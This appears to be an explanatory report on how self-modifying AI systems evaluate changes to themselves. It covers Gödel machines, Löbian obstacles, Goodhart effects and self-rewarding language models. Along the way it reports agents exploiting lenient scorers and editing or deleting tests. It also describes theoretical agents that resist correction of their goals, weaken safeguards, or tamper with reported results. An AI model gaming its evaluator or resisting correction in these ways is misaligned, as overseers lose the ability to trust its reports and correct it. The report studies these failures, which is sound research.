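# How self-modifying AI systems judge whether a change to themselves is an improvement

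## The self-modification loop and what "better" can mean

A self-modifying AI system changes part of itself and then keeps working in the changed form. It may change its instructions, its program code, the data it learns from, or the numbers that store what it has learned. In the 1960s, the mathematician I. J. Good wrote about machines that design better machines. In 2003, the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber gave the idea a formal version, the Gödel machine, which rewrites its own code only once it has proved that the rewrite will help. The subject remained mostly theoretical for a long time afterward, but it is now a busy branch of engineering. In *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI*, Chen, Wang and Qu (2026) gathered 1,250 papers from 2024 to 2026 on AI systems that take part in their own improvement, and 74% of them were from 2026.

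A language model can now propose as many changes as anyone will pay for, but telling the good ones from the bad ones is harder. Chen and colleagues define self-improvement as taking part in producing a better version of oneself, where some evaluator determines what "better" means. They trace every failure they describe to this dependence on an evaluator.

### Some machine-learning terms

A language model is a program that takes a text and computes how likely each possible next piece of text is. It writes answers or program code by repeatedly choosing a piece and adding it to the text. Its output depends on its weights, which are billions of numbers in current models. To set the weights, a training algorithm shows the model examples, measures its error, and computes the gradient, the direction of change in the weights that would raise the error fastest. It then moves the weights a small step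 in the opposite direction. Fine-tuning continues this process on a model that already works, using a smaller, more selective set of examples.

Reinforcement learning trains a model without worked answers. The model makes attempts, something gives each attempt a score, called the reward, and training makes the high-scoring attempts more likely. A program can compute the reward for a mathematics problem by checking the final answer, but nobody has such a program for a good explanation or a polite refusal. For these, developers use preference training, in which people or another model compare two answers to the same prompt and mark the better one. In the older method, developers train a second model, the reward model, to predict those marks, and use its predictions as the reward. Direct preference optimisation (DPO), introduced in 2023, needs no reward model. It adjusts the weights to make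 the preferred answer in each pair more likely relative to the rejected one, and it measures this gain against a frozen copy of the original model, which discourages large departures from that model.

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with an agreed way of scoring them. In SWE-bench, which matters for several systems below, each task is to write a code change that fixes a real problem reported in one of 12 open-source Python projects. OpenAI's *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified* explains that the model never sees the tests, and that a task counts as passed only if all of them pass. Some tests check the fix, and others check that nothing else broke.

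Most of the systems in this report are agents. An agent is a language model that runs in a loop, uses tools and reads the results. The code around the model, which controls its prompts, tools, memory and search, is called the harness.

### The loop

The version of the system now in use is the incumbent. A part of the system called the proposer suggests a change, and applying the change to the incumbent yields a candidate. An evaluator gives the candidate a score. The evaluator may be a proof, a test set, a game result or a model that acts as judge. An acceptance rule turns the score into a decision. If the rule rejects the candidate, the incumbent stays; if it accepts, the candidate becomes the successor, and the next round starts from there. Zhou, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *From Existing Methods to New Research Ideas*, write a round as

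A(t+1) = R( A(t), F( P( A(t) ) ) )

where A(t) is the system in round t, P generates a candidate, F returns it together with feedback, and R decides what to retain. Some systems depart from the single chain. The Darwin Gödel Machine, a coding agent that edits its own program, keeps an archive of old versions and may start a round from any of them.

*AutoResearch-RL* (2026) describes a small prototype by the researcher Andrej Karpathy that contains the whole loop. A language model edits the file that trains another, small model, and the edited file runs for exactly five minutes. The language model then commits or reverts the edit based on one number, the bits per byte that the small model needs to encode text it has not trained on (lower is better). Even this simple evaluator depends on a choice of run length, since the edit that helps most in five minutes may not help most in five days.

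Acceptance rules differ in whether they require a gain. *Infinity Machine* (Ganesan, 2026) presents a research agent that accepts a candidate only if its score falls by no more than 0.03 on either of two task sets, one that the proposer learns from and one held back, and its running cost is at most 1.5 times the incumbent's. This rule does not require the score to rise. If it rises by more than 0.3, a human reviews the change before it takes effect, presumably because a jump of that size is more likely to be a fault in the scoring. In *Grounded Recursive Self-Improvement of Robot Agents* (Yang and Xu, 2026), a candidate must pass at least three more validation trials than the incumbent and be no less safe.

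What the loop may change also varies:

- **Prompts and harness.** Ganesan's agent rewrites its own prompts, tools, stored skills and the procedure by which it proposes edits.
- **Training data.** The system in *Self-Adapting Language Models* (2025), known as SEAL, writes its own fine-tuning examples and receives a reward according to how well the updated model then performs.
- **Weights.** Fan, He and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models Can Rewrite Their Own Weights*, let a model with 27 billion weights overwrite some of them by code it writes itself, without gradients, and test the edited version against the unedited one on the same problems.
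- **Architecture**, meaning the layout of the computation that the weights plug into. ASI-Arch, from Xu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Neural Architecture Discovery via Autonomous Evolution*, ran 1,773 experiments and reported 105 designs that beat the existing ones of their type.

ASI-Arch is self-modifying only in a loose sense, because the model doing the search designs other models rather than itself. It still has the same problem of judging whether a change is an improvement.

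### Three things "better" can mean

The usual meaning is a higher score on the measured tasks. It is the only one that most evaluators register.

"Better" can also mean better at making further improvements, which is what people mean by recursive self-improvement. *A Survey on Self-Improving Test-Time Intelligence* (2026) defines this by whether a kept change alters how the system produces the next one. A rising score is not enough to establish that, because a system can keep finding useful edits without changing how it proposes them. To distinguish the two cases, *Hyperagents* (2026) compares its system with a version in which the part that writes the modifications stays in its initial state.

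"Better" can also mean that a successor comes closer to what its designers intended, including things they did not think to measure.

An invented example shows how an agent's score can rise while the code it writes gets worse and the agent itself becomes harder to modify. A company runs a coding agent that may edit its own harness. The evaluator is a set of 200 programming tasks with tests, and the incumbent passes 120. The proposer adds a rule to the harness: when a test fails, find the function responsible and add a branch for the failing case. The candidate passes 134, and the acceptance rule, which depends only on the count, keeps it. After ten rounds of such edits, the agent passes 150. But its functions now run to hundreds of lines, the same logic appears in four places, and an engineer needs a day to change a date format, which used to take an hour. The company wanted software that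 its engineers could maintain, so by that standard the successors have been getting worse. The agent has also been patching its harness in the same style, so in round eleven the proposer has to edit tangled code, and more of its candidates fail to run at all.

Evidence from real coding agents makes this believable, although it does not come from self-modifying loops. In *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), the evaluation organisation METR asked four maintainers of three open-source projects to review 296 AI-written code changes without telling them who or what had written each one. Roughly half of the changes that passed the automated tests would not have been merged, even after adjusting for the maintainers' own inconsistency (they rejected about a third of human changes that the projects had in fact accepted). The agents had one attempt each and no chance to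 respond to comments, and the newest model was Claude Sonnet 4.5, so the exact share is dated. *SlopCodeBench* (Orlanski, Roy and colleagues, 2026) tested agents that repeatedly extended their own code. Over 36 problems and 15 models, complexity became more concentrated in already complicated functions in 77% of runs, and redundant code grew in 75.5%. Prompts that asked for quality reduced these problems at the start but did not slow their growth. The study shows a kind of damage that accumulates and that a pass count does not measure. It does not cleanly show code decaying while test results improve, because correctness also fell as the problems went on.

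In their robot study, Yang and Xu measured all three meanings of "better" separately in a real self-modifying system. A language model with frozen weights drives a simulated arm, and the loop may change only the rules and facts in the text the model reads. Task scores clearly improved, with harnesses from five runs passing between 18 and 42 more of 99 trials on unfamiliar tasks than the starting harness did. The system could also rewrite the instructions its proposer follows. It kept one such rewrite, which led to higher-scoring harnesses, but three runs for each set of instructions were too few to distinguish the difference from chance. For safety, the arm was not supposed to touch the table, but it did so seven times on the unfamiliar tasks, always under an improved harness and always with a part of the finger that sits 12 mm below the point whose position the tools report. Seven is a small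 count, but the agent had no way to observe the hazard, and more rounds of the same loop would not have given it one.

### Proxies, targets and Goodhart's law

An evaluator's score is a proxy, a measurable stand-in for the target, which is what the person using it wants. Test passes stand in for good software, and in preference training, labels on pairs of answers stand in for helpfulness. A proxy usually correlates with its target, but selecting on the proxy weakens that correlation. The economist Charles Goodhart wrote in 1975, about monetary policy, that a statistical regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it" for purposes of control.

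Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, separate four mechanisms behind this. The simplest requires nothing but noise. Let

M = G + X

where M is the measured gain of a candidate, G its true gain and X an independent error. Choosing the candidate with the highest M favours a high G, but it favours a lucky X as well. If G and X both follow normal distributions centred on zero, with variances g² and x², then a candidate that measures m has an expected true gain of m · g²/(g² + x²), and the rest is error.

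Suppose the candidates' true gains have a standard deviation of 3 points, and so does the measurement error. On average, half of any measured gain is then real. The best of 10 candidates will appear to beat the incumbent by about 6.5 points but will really beat it by about 3.3. The best of 1,000 will appear to beat it by about 13.8 points but will really beat it by about 6.9. The larger search finds a better candidate, but it also doubles the overstatement. If the candidates actually perform no differently from the incumbent, all of the measured gain is error, and a loop that keeps the winner makes a false acceptance, which means keeping a change that does not improve true performance.

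Noise of this sort inflates scores without making selection harmful. Selection usually becomes harmful when the evaluator is accurate only for familiar kinds of candidates (Manheim and Garrabrant's "extremal" case). A reward model, for example, learns from ordinary answers. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) describes how hard optimisation against it pushes a language model towards answers that were rare in the reward model's training data, where superficial marks of quality dominate the score. True quality then rises for a while, peaks and falls, a curve that Chen and colleagues credit to work by Gao and co-workers on reward models. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) ties the outcome to how often extreme errors occur compared with extreme true values. As large errors become relatively more common, they account for more of the top scores, until searching harder stops helping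 and then makes the expected result worse.

The other two mechanisms involve acting on the measure. A change can raise the score without improving the target, as when a coding agent deletes a failing test, or a party with its own goals can exploit the fact that someone else selects on the score. Reward hacking, the general term for raising a proxy without achieving what it was meant to measure, requires no bad intent. *A Vocabulary for Multi-Agent Automated Research Systems* (2026) treats the gap between proxy and target as a property of the evaluator that widens with optimisation pressure, whatever the optimiser is trying to do.

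Proxies can also fail when they no longer distinguish between strong candidates. Iacob, Jovanović and colleagues, who build agents that edit their own code, found that long searches against a fixed evaluation stalled because every strong candidate scored about the same.

### When the system is its own judge

The calculation above assumed that the evaluator's error is independent of the candidate. That is reasonable when an outside test set does the scoring, but not when a model grades its own work, as in self-rewarding models, which train on scores they give themselves. The misconception that produced a wrong answer is still present when the same weights grade that answer. Chen and colleagues report this effect in reinforcement learning when the reward depends on the model's confidence, with the largest rewards for mistakes going to those the model is most confident about. Repeating the grading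 does not fix this, because averaging ten grades reduces their random error but not the error they share.

Separate models can share a bias too. In experiments by Iacob and colleagues, language-model reviewers accepted AI-written papers up to 1.91 times as readily as human-written ones. Partly for such reasons, Chen and colleagues rank evaluators by trustworthiness: formal proof checkers, then tests and other results of running code, then learned judges, and finally a model's own confidence. They observe that systems with higher-ranked evaluators have shown stronger self-improvement, but call this a qualitative pattern rather than a measured law.

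The remaining difficulty is keeping the proposer from changing the evaluator, which is often a file on the proposer's machine. If the proposer may edit any file, editing the evaluator can be the easiest way to get a higher score. Designers therefore block its access to the evaluator. Ganesan divides the system into a part the agent may rewrite and a part it may not, and puts everything that could alter the agent's grade in the second part. Many systems also use a hidden test, a set of problems with known answers that neither the proposer nor the candidate can see. In one version of the weight-editing experiment by Fan and colleagues, before the model decides whether to submit an edit, the surrounding software checks it once on reserved problems that the model cannot read or practise on.

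Write-protecting a scorer does not ensure that it measures improvement correctly. Ganesan's agents could not alter their scorers, yet they exploited lenient ones four times, usually within a single round. In a later run, an agent wrote the scorer. Other agents audited the scorer and did a blind re-check of the final result, but none noticed that it gave higher scores to worse results.

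## Proving that a change helps before making it

Proving that a change helps avoids the risk that lucky measurements will make it look better than it is. If the axioms are true and every step follows from them, the conclusion holds for all the cases it covers, including untested ones. The Gödel machine accepts a change to its own program only if it has such a proof.

### The Gödel machine

*Gödel Machines* (Schmidhuber, 2003) describes a computer whose initial program has two parts. One part interacts with the outside world and can be any existing learning algorithm, even a poor one. The other part, the proof searcher, looks for a rewrite of the whole program and a proof that the rewrite is worth making.

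The designer first writes down the goal as a utility function. A typical choice is expected future reward:

u(s, Env) = E[ r(now) + r(now + 1) + … + r(T) | s, Env ]

Here s is the machine's entire internal state, including its program; Env is the state of the environment; and r(t) is the reward at step t. Proof search uses up steps that could have earned reward, so u reflects that lost reward.

The designer then stores a list of axioms in the program. Some describe how each hardware instruction changes the machine's state. Others describe rewards. In one of Schmidhuber's examples, the total reward rises by 3 whenever two particular input bits are both 1. Other axioms cover the designer's assumptions about the environment, the program's own starting code, the utility function, arithmetic and probability theory. A program can contain a full description of itself without circularity, just as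 some programs print their own source code.

The proof searcher runs many small programs, called proof techniques. A proof technique can append an axiom to the current proof, apply a rule of inference to earlier lines, or record the current contents of part of the memory as a fact. No permitted instruction can insert a line that doesn't follow. The technique also writes a candidate program. The searcher gives more time to techniques with a higher prior probability, which in the simplest version means shorter ones, and it doubles the time in each phase. If a technique w has probability P(w), the search takes on the order of 1/P(w) times as long as running w alone. In a language with 10 instructions, a technique 30 instructions long has a probability of 10⁻³⁰, so the search takes on the order of 10³⁰ times as long.

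The search succeeds when the last line of a proof has this form, which Schmidhuber calls the target theorem:

u(state at time t₁, with the switch on) > u(state at time t₁, with the switch off)

Turning the switch on hands control to the candidate, while leaving it off lets the current program keep searching for other rewrites. Once a proof ends in such a line, a checking routine confirms that t₁ has not yet passed, turns the switch on and starts the candidate, which may overwrite everything, including the proof searcher and the axioms.

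Unusually, the right-hand side of this acceptance rule, the value of continuing to search, includes the value of any better rewrite that the current program would find later, so the machine switches only if switching now is better than waiting. Schmidhuber's global optimality theorem follows almost directly. It states that if a formula can express the utility function and the axioms are consistent, every rewrite the machine makes has higher expected utility than continuing to search. The comparison also includes a rewrite's effects on later rewrites, since these affect reward too. A proof would therefore show that the successor is better at further improvement wherever that matters to the goal.

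A rewrite is "globally optimal" here only relative to what the current program's own searcher would go on to find, and the best possible program may be one that searcher can't find. The theorem also doesn't guarantee that the machine will ever rewrite itself. If it never finds a proof, it keeps running its initial program.

### Why the design has stayed on paper

Some useful rewrites cannot be proved useful, and a Gödel machine must ignore them. Kurt Gödel showed in 1931 that any consistent axiom system rich enough for arithmetic leaves some true statements unprovable, and the statement that a rewrite helps may be one of them. Schmidhuber regards this as a limit that humans share. The machine also cannot use a proof that it lacks the time or memory to find.

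Rewrites that are easy to prove useful tend to be narrow. Schmidhuber's example is a change that doubles the speed of a subroutine in the proof searcher, which obviously saves more time than it takes to install. It would be harder for a coding agent to prove that adding a second round of testing to its harness raises expected utility. The proof would need axioms about which tasks people will send, how often the language model's first attempt fails, and how often a second round finds the fault. Nobody can derive those facts from a description of the hardware, and a better theorem prover would speed up the search without supplying them.

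The axioms also have to be true, but the theorem assumes only that they are consistent. If they are consistent but describe the world incorrectly, the machine may prove that a harmful rewrite is beneficial. Physical hardware also makes errors, and Schmidhuber suggests that a realistic version would prove statements that hold only with some probability. The designer must then get those probabilities right. Schmidhuber ends his paper by asking which theorems a practical machine should start with as axioms.

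Later systems named after the Gödel machine do not require proof that a change helps. The Darwin Gödel Machine uses benchmark scores instead, and the Statistical Gödel Machine uses statistical evidence.

### Trusting a successor that reasons equally well

Many rewrites would help only through proofs that the successor finds later, so the current system would have to rely on proofs it has never seen. *New report* (2015), the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's summary of a paper by Benja Fallenstein and Nate Soares, explains why this is unavoidable. An agent that could predict a smarter successor's actions in detail would already be as smart as the successor, so an agent must reason about a smarter successor in general terms. This requirement is known as the Vingean principle.

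In *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI*, Yudkowsky and Herreshoff (2013) studied agents that approve the construction of very similar agents with similar goals, which approve others in turn, like a repeating pattern of tiles. Löb's theorem, a result in logic, creates a problem for the most direct way of formalising such agents, and they named this problem the Löbian obstacle.

Suppose that the incumbent and the proposed successor both use the axiom system T, and that each acts only when it has a proof in T that the action will achieve the goal. The incumbent can then show that, for any action b the successor takes,

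T proves that b achieves the goal.

What it needs is the simpler statement

b achieves the goal.

To get from the first line to the second in general, the incumbent must prove in T that everything T proves is true. Löb's theorem, published by Martin Löb in 1955, rules this out, because T can prove "if T proves φ, then φ" only for statements φ that it can already prove. The incumbent would therefore have to check the successor's conclusions one by one, which the Vingean principle implies it cannot do.

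A stronger formal system can prove that a weaker one is sound. Let T₀ be ordinary arithmetic, let T₁ be T₀ plus the assumption that everything T₀ proves is true, and build T₂ from T₁ in the same way, and so on. An AI that uses T₁₀ can accept a successor that uses T₉, which can accept one that uses T₈. After ten replacements, the sequence reaches T₀ and has to stop. Starting at T₁₀₀₀ only delays this, and each successor can prove less than its predecessor, even though a self-improving system is meant to become more capable.

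Adding an axiom to T stating that whatever T proves is true makes matters worse, because by Löb's theorem T would then prove every statement, including false ones. The procrastination paradox illustrates the danger. An agent's goal is to have a button pressed someday. It builds a successor for tomorrow and reasons that the successor will act only on a proof that the button gets pressed, so there is no need to press it today. Each successor reasons the same way, so none of them ever presses the button.

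Later work replaces certainty with probability. Stuart Armstrong pointed out in 2013 that Löb's theorem does not hold for probabilistic reasoning, as Demski, Hsia and Rapoport recount in *Understanding Trust* (2025). *Logical Induction* (2016), by Scott Garrabrant and colleagues, describes an algorithm that assigns probabilities to mathematical statements before it has a proof either way, and revises them as it keeps computing. It treats the probabilities as prices for bets, and sets them so that no sufficiently simple betting strategy can exploit them without limit.

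The algorithm learns to trust its future beliefs. If it is certain that it will later assign a statement a probability of 0.9, it comes to assign about 0.9 now. It does not expect its future beliefs to be wrong in any particular direction. According to *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (2017), this trust covers all its reasoning, including conclusions reached without proof. The formal statement gives the algorithm only limited-precision access to its future beliefs, which rules out paradoxical statements about them.

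These results are of little immediate use for deciding whether to accept a candidate, because they describe long-run behaviour. Demski and colleagues note that the early beliefs can be almost anything. The algorithm also needs a rule for choosing actions. Demski and colleagues favour updateless decision theory, which selects the action that the agent would have wanted to commit to in advance, but logical induction does not yet support a suitable version of it.

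Demski and colleagues sketch proofs that agents following this rule never strictly prefer to modify themselves. In the most realistic version, the agent knows how its later self will choose actions but not which actions it will take. The assumptions are strong. Each modification may change only one future response, and the agent must judge the value of its best future action as accurately as if it already knew the action. Demski and colleagues compare this to knowing how good your next chess move will be before knowing what it is. Such a theorem gives conditions under which an agent has no reason to modify itself, but it doesn't help the agent identify which changes would be improvements.

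An easier approach is to prevent the system from modifying part of itself. A reader commenting on *seeking collaborators*, Demski's online post about this research, suggested assuming that the learning algorithm has a fixed top level that still allows the rest to become very powerful. Ganesan's research agent has a more modest fixed part, the protected code that holds its scorers. But a system with a fixed part loses what made the Gödel machine attractive, the ability to improve every part of itself.

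### Judging a change by the present goal

A Gödel machine can replace even its utility function, but only if it can prove that the switch would increase utility as measured by the current function. Schmidhuber argues that this requirement prevents the machine from adopting a bogus function just because it would assign huge rewards.

Steve Omohundro argued more generally in 2008 that an intelligent system will tend to preserve its goals, because it is more likely to achieve them if its future versions pursue them too. *Model-based Utility Functions* (Hibbard, 2011) proved one version of this argument. *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (Everitt, Filan and colleagues, 2016) found that the argument works for some agents and fails for others, depending on how the agent calculates the value of a future.

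In one example, an agent plays chess through a text interface and receives a reward for legal moves and wins. A bug in the interface lets it submit a command that replaces its utility function with one that always returns 1, the maximum.

A "hedonistic" agent rates each future step by the utility function it will have then. After the command, it rates every step 1, whatever happens on the board. If each step counts γ times as much as the one before, with γ between 0 and 1, the total is 1/(1 − γ). No plan can exceed that total, so issuing the command is optimal.

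An "ignorant" agent rates the future by its present utility function, but predicts its later actions as if its present policy (the rule that selects an action for every possible history) would always choose them. If the agent is playing chess, it gives two plans with the same moves the same value, even if one of them also rewrites the agent. It is therefore indifferent to rewriting itself and may wreck itself by accident.

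A "realistic" agent also uses its present utility function, but correctly predicts that the modified version will choose the later moves. A successor that is satisfied with any result would play worse chess, so the agent gives the command a low value. Everitt and colleagues prove that if such an agent starts with an optimal policy, every policy it later adopts acts equally well by the original utility function in all the situations the agent actually reaches. The agent assigns every observation a probability above zero, so adopting a policy that acts worse after any observation would have a lower expected value than keeping the original, and an optimal agent would not do it. Hibbard had shown only that at least one optimal policy leaves the agent unmodified. The newer theorem covers all optimal policies, including those that break ties arbitrarily.

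The theorem assumes a perfect planner that knows what each self-modification would do. It also assumes that neither the agent's beliefs about its observations nor its utility function depends on the modifications. Real systems have to estimate the effects of an edit and often get them wrong. The theorem also doesn't cover tampering with the evidence. The realistic agent would leave its utility function alone, but might still alter the chess program so that it reports wins.

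Goal preservation can also work against the designers. If they specified the utility function badly, a realistic agent will resist having it corrected. If they meant the function to change as the agent learns more about what people want, the agent will prefer to modify itself so that it stops learning. It may also remove its tendency to try unfamiliar actions, since doing so usually lowers expected utility.

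The same choice arises in any loop that can change its own evaluator. Scoring a candidate with its own grader rewards leniency, which is the hedonistic agent's mistake. Scoring it with the current version's grader prevents this, but any fault in that grader then passes from one round to the next.

### Gaining utility and staying able to learn

A system that keeps its goal fixed can still lose the ability to learn how to achieve it. In *On the Statistical Limits of Self-Improving Agents*, Wang, Dorchen and Jin (2025) analysed an agent that, like the Gödel machine, changes itself only after proving that the change raises its utility. Its proofs cover only the immediate gain on the evidence it already has. A change can therefore raise utility now while widening the range of functions the agent might end up using, so much that it has too little data to choose among them. Wang and colleagues call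 this conflict the utility-learning tension.

One measure of that range is the VC dimension, the largest number of examples that a family of functions can label in every possible way. Take a learner that sorts points on a line into two classes by the sign of a polynomial of degree d. Its VC dimension is d + 1. Given 20 examples, a polynomial of degree 19 can match any labels, even random ones, so a perfect fit is no evidence of how well the learner will classify the next point. If the learner raises the degree whenever this improves its fit to the data, a series of real improvements can leave it in this position.

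The main theorem concerns the family of all functions that the agent's edits could ever lead it to. Wang and colleagues prove that enough examples are guaranteed to bring the agent's error close to the lowest possible in that family, wherever the examples come from, if and only if the family has a finite VC dimension. Limiting each version of the agent separately is not enough, because an endless sequence of families can contain a match for any set of labels even if each family has only one function and therefore a VC dimension of 0.

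The risk depends on the agent's utility function and on the data. The proof that an agent will drive itself past the limit uses a utility function with an explicit bonus for greater capacity. Without the bonus, an agent can still cross the limit, but it need not. An agent that loses the worst-case guarantee may still learn, and Wang and colleagues acknowledge that large neural networks often do far better on new data than such bounds predict. Any real computer has a finite memory, so its combined family is always finite, and the practical question is whether that family is small compared with the amount of data.

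As a remedy they propose an acceptance rule with two conditions, the Two-Gate rule. The candidate must come from a family, fixed in advance, whose VC dimension is at most K. On a separate validation set it must also satisfy

candidate's measured error ≤ incumbent's measured error − (2ε + τ)

where τ is the real gain required and ε is a margin that, with high probability, exceeds the gap between measured and true error for every function in the family. The rule counts ε twice because the measurement may flatter the candidate and be too harsh on the incumbent. With high probability, every accepted change then lowers the true error by at least τ. This also limits how long the loop can run. If the incumbent starts with an error of 30%, the best function in the family has 10%, and τ is 2 percentage points, the rule can accept at most ten changes.

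The required margin can be large. It is roughly proportional to √(K/n), where n is the number of validation examples. With K = 100 and n = 10,000, and taking the unknown constant in the formula as 1, ε is about 0.1. A candidate must then reduce the measured error by more than 20 percentage points, and most real improvements would fail that test. The guarantee also requires examples drawn independently from a source that does not change, and a computable limit on capacity that stays valid when several edits combine.

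The rule is useless if the agent can freely edit it. A cap on capacity blocks some changes that would raise utility, so an agent that pursues utility may have a reason to weaken the cap. Wang and colleagues suggest making the rule unchangeable, enforcing it from outside, or requiring every edit to the rule to preserve the cap. They do not claim to have solved the problem of keeping the safeguard itself secure. The third option requires a system to certify how it will judge future changes, much as the tiling agents had to.

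*Agentic Safety is an Epistemic Property, Not a Behavioral One* (2026) applies the argument to safety training. Preference training, written principles and red-teaming (deliberate attempts to provoke bad behaviour) give a model a finite number of corrections, which have to generalise to untested situations. If the system can enlarge its own capacity without limit, those corrections may eventually stop generalising. The argument rests on a worst-case theorem, so it shows that the guarantee can disappear, but not how soon corrections would stop working in a real system.

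## Language models that grade their own answers

Hardly any useful changes to a language model come with a proof that they are improvements, so developers have to estimate which outputs are better and train the model towards those. A language model can grade almost any text faster and at lower cost than people can, and the cheapest one to use is the model that wrote the text. It grades without being given the correct answer, which makes it a reference-free judge, so the results of training depend heavily on how often it mistakes a bad answer for a good one.

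### Training on self-assigned scores

In *Self-Rewarding Language Models* (2024), Yuan, Pang and colleagues built a training loop that several later systems extend. They first fine-tuned the 70-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama 2 on 3,200 human-written answers and 1,630 examples of how to grade an answer. A separate, fixed model then supplied new prompts. For each prompt, the model in training wrote four answers and scored each one three times on a rubric that adds one point each for relevance, coverage, usefulness, clarity and expertise. The answers with the highest and lowest average scores became a preference pair, unless they tied. The researchers then trained the model on several thousand of these pairs using direct preference optimization (DPO). The updated model wrote and graded the answers for the next round.

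The model's scores for its own answers determine the training data here. Each updated model automatically replaces the previous one, with no rule that compares the two first. However, Yuan and colleagues did use an outside judge, Anthropic's Claude 2, to compare versions saved during training so they could decide when to stop.

| | Before self-graded training | After one round | After two rounds |
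|---|---|---|---|
| Win rate against GPT-4 Turbo | 9.94% | 15.38% | 20.44% |
| Judge's agreement with human rankings of answer pairs | 78.7% | 80.4% | 81.7% |
| Average answer length (first column = 1) | 1 | 1.4 | 2.3 |
| Accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems | 60.3% | 59.3% | 57.7% |

The win rate doubled, but GPT-4 judged those comparisons, and language-model judges tend to favour long answers. In a blind comparison on only 50 prompts, the researchers also judged later versions to be better. The model's grading improved too, with agreement with people rising three percentage points over the two rounds. The 1,630 grading examples had improved it far more, since a model fine-tuned without them agreed with people only 65.1% of the time.

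Performance in mathematics improved little, and accuracy on GSM8K fell slightly. Yuan and colleagues thought this was because their starting prompts contained too few reasoning tasks. *Process-based Self-Rewarding Language Models* (2025) addressed this weakness by having the model grade solutions step by step.

### Training the judge as well

The training pairs in that first loop contain answers, not judgements, so grading improves only as a side effect. *Meta-Rewarding Language Models* (2024) added a third role, the meta-judge, in which the model compares two of its own judgements and picks the more accurate one. Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a smaller Meta model, wrote seven answers to each prompt and graded each answer 11 times. For the answer whose grades varied most, the meta-judge compared the judgements in pairs, in both orders. DPO then trained the model on the best and worst judgements as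 well as the best and worst answers. To stop answers from growing longer, the system treated answers with nearly equal scores as ties and chose the shortest.

After four rounds, the model's length-adjusted win rate against GPT-4 Turbo rose from 22.9% to 39.4%. The same loop without a meta-judge reached 35.5%. It is less clear that the model became a better judge. On 170 pairs of answers that GPT-4 had already ranked, the starting model agreed with GPT-4 56.0% of the time and the final model 57.4%. Guessing would give 50%. Agreement with human rankings rose at first, but the gain did not last.

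The meta-judge also developed a bias towards high scores. When two judgements gave different scores, it initially preferred the higher one 63% of the time. After one round of training, it did so 98% of the time. The judge learned from these choices, and its average score for answers from the unchanged starting model rose from 4.1 to more than 4.7 out of 5. Measuring progress by the model's own scores would therefore have shown a large improvement in answers that had not changed. Replacing the evaluator during a run always makes scores from different rounds hard to compare, and in this case each new evaluator was more lenient than the last. The researchers trained the judge for only two of the four rounds, and they report that its bias held back further improvement.

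*Meta-Judging with Large Language Models* (Silva, Mendes and Gonçalo Oliveira, 2026) reviews later designs, some of which use panels of models to check a judgement. The review still lists the models' shared biases as an unsolved problem.

### The generation–verification gap

A model can learn from its own grades only if it recognises good answers more reliably than it writes them. Song, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Mind the Gap*, made this measurable. They sample many answers from a model, let it discard those it grades poorly, and define the generation–verification gap as

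gap = accuracy of the answers it keeps − accuracy of all its answers

Suppose that a share a of the answers is correct, and that the model keeps correct answers at a rate t and wrong ones at a rate f. The accuracy of the answers it keeps is then

a·t / (a·t + (1 − a)·f)

which exceeds a only if t is greater than f. A model that is right 40% of the time, keeps 90% of its correct answers and keeps 60% of its wrong ones ends up with a filtered set that is 50% correct, a gap of 10 percentage points. If it kept wrong answers as readily as correct ones, the gap would be zero and training on the filtered set would teach it nothing about correctness.

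Song and colleagues drew 128 answers per question from models of several families and sizes. On mathematics, small models such as Llama 2 7B had no positive gap with nearly every grading method, although they got a fair number of answers right. With a stable grading method, the gap, measured as a share of the possible improvement, grew steadily with the computation used to train the model.

The task mattered as much as the size. On trivia questions, filtering changed accuracy by less than one percentage point at every size, even for a model that answered 41% correctly, because checking a remembered fact takes the same knowledge as producing it. Filtering should in theory help more with sudoku, because checking a filled grid is much easier than solving one. But on 4-by-4 puzzles, only the largest models benefited, and the smaller ones gained almost nothing. Qwen-2 72B, from the Chinese company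 Alibaba, solved 8.8% of the puzzles, and filtering by its own grades added 17 points. Song and colleagues suspect that the smaller models were trained on plenty of checked mathematics but very little checked sudoku.

The gap also shrinks as the loop repeats. In models with 7 to 72 billion weights, it fell almost to zero within two or three rounds of training on self-selected answers, at about the same rate regardless of size. The answers also became less varied, so although a single attempt was more likely to be correct, a large set of attempts was less likely to include a correct answer. If a model rejects its rare correct answers to a hard question, repeated training will make it settle on a common wrong one.

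Even the gain that did appear was partly spurious. After the first round, two models scored higher than the filtered data they were trained on because they had learned to put the final answer where the scoring program checked for it. Measuring the gap before training, as Song and colleagues do, avoids counting this as better judgement.

### Do models favour their own answers?

The rate f in that formula may differ between a model's own mistakes and other models' mistakes. A judge shows self-preference if it rates its own text above other text that people consider equally good. *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations* (2024) reported self-preference in leading models of the time. When the researchers fine-tuned models to be better or worse at recognising their own writing, self-preference rose or fell roughly in proportion.

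Much of the bias measured in such studies may come from uncertainty. When a question is hard, a judge is likely to get it wrong and then grade the answers to it almost at random. If it happens to pick its own wrong answer, the choice looks like favouritism. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) estimated the effect of this uncertainty from comparisons that did not include the judge's own answer. Across reproductions of four well-known studies, uncertainty accounted for an average of 89.6% of the measured self-preference, and half of the experiments lost statistical significance.

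The remaining bias would be tolerable in a training loop if it mostly favoured good answers, and sometimes it does. *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* (2025) found that capable models often prefer their own answers because those answers are better. But when a model's own answer was wrong and the alternative was right, stronger models chose their own more often than weaker ones did. *Mitigating Self-Preference by Authorship Obfuscation* (2025) found, for example, that DeepSeek's V3 model was a more accurate judge than Meta's Llama-4-Scout overall, but a less accurate one when its own answer was wrong. *Verification Mirage* (2026) tested six models on questions about medical images and found that, on average, they preferred their own answers more strongly when those answers were wrong. Uncertainty may also explain part of this, since models mostly make mistakes on questions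 they find hard.

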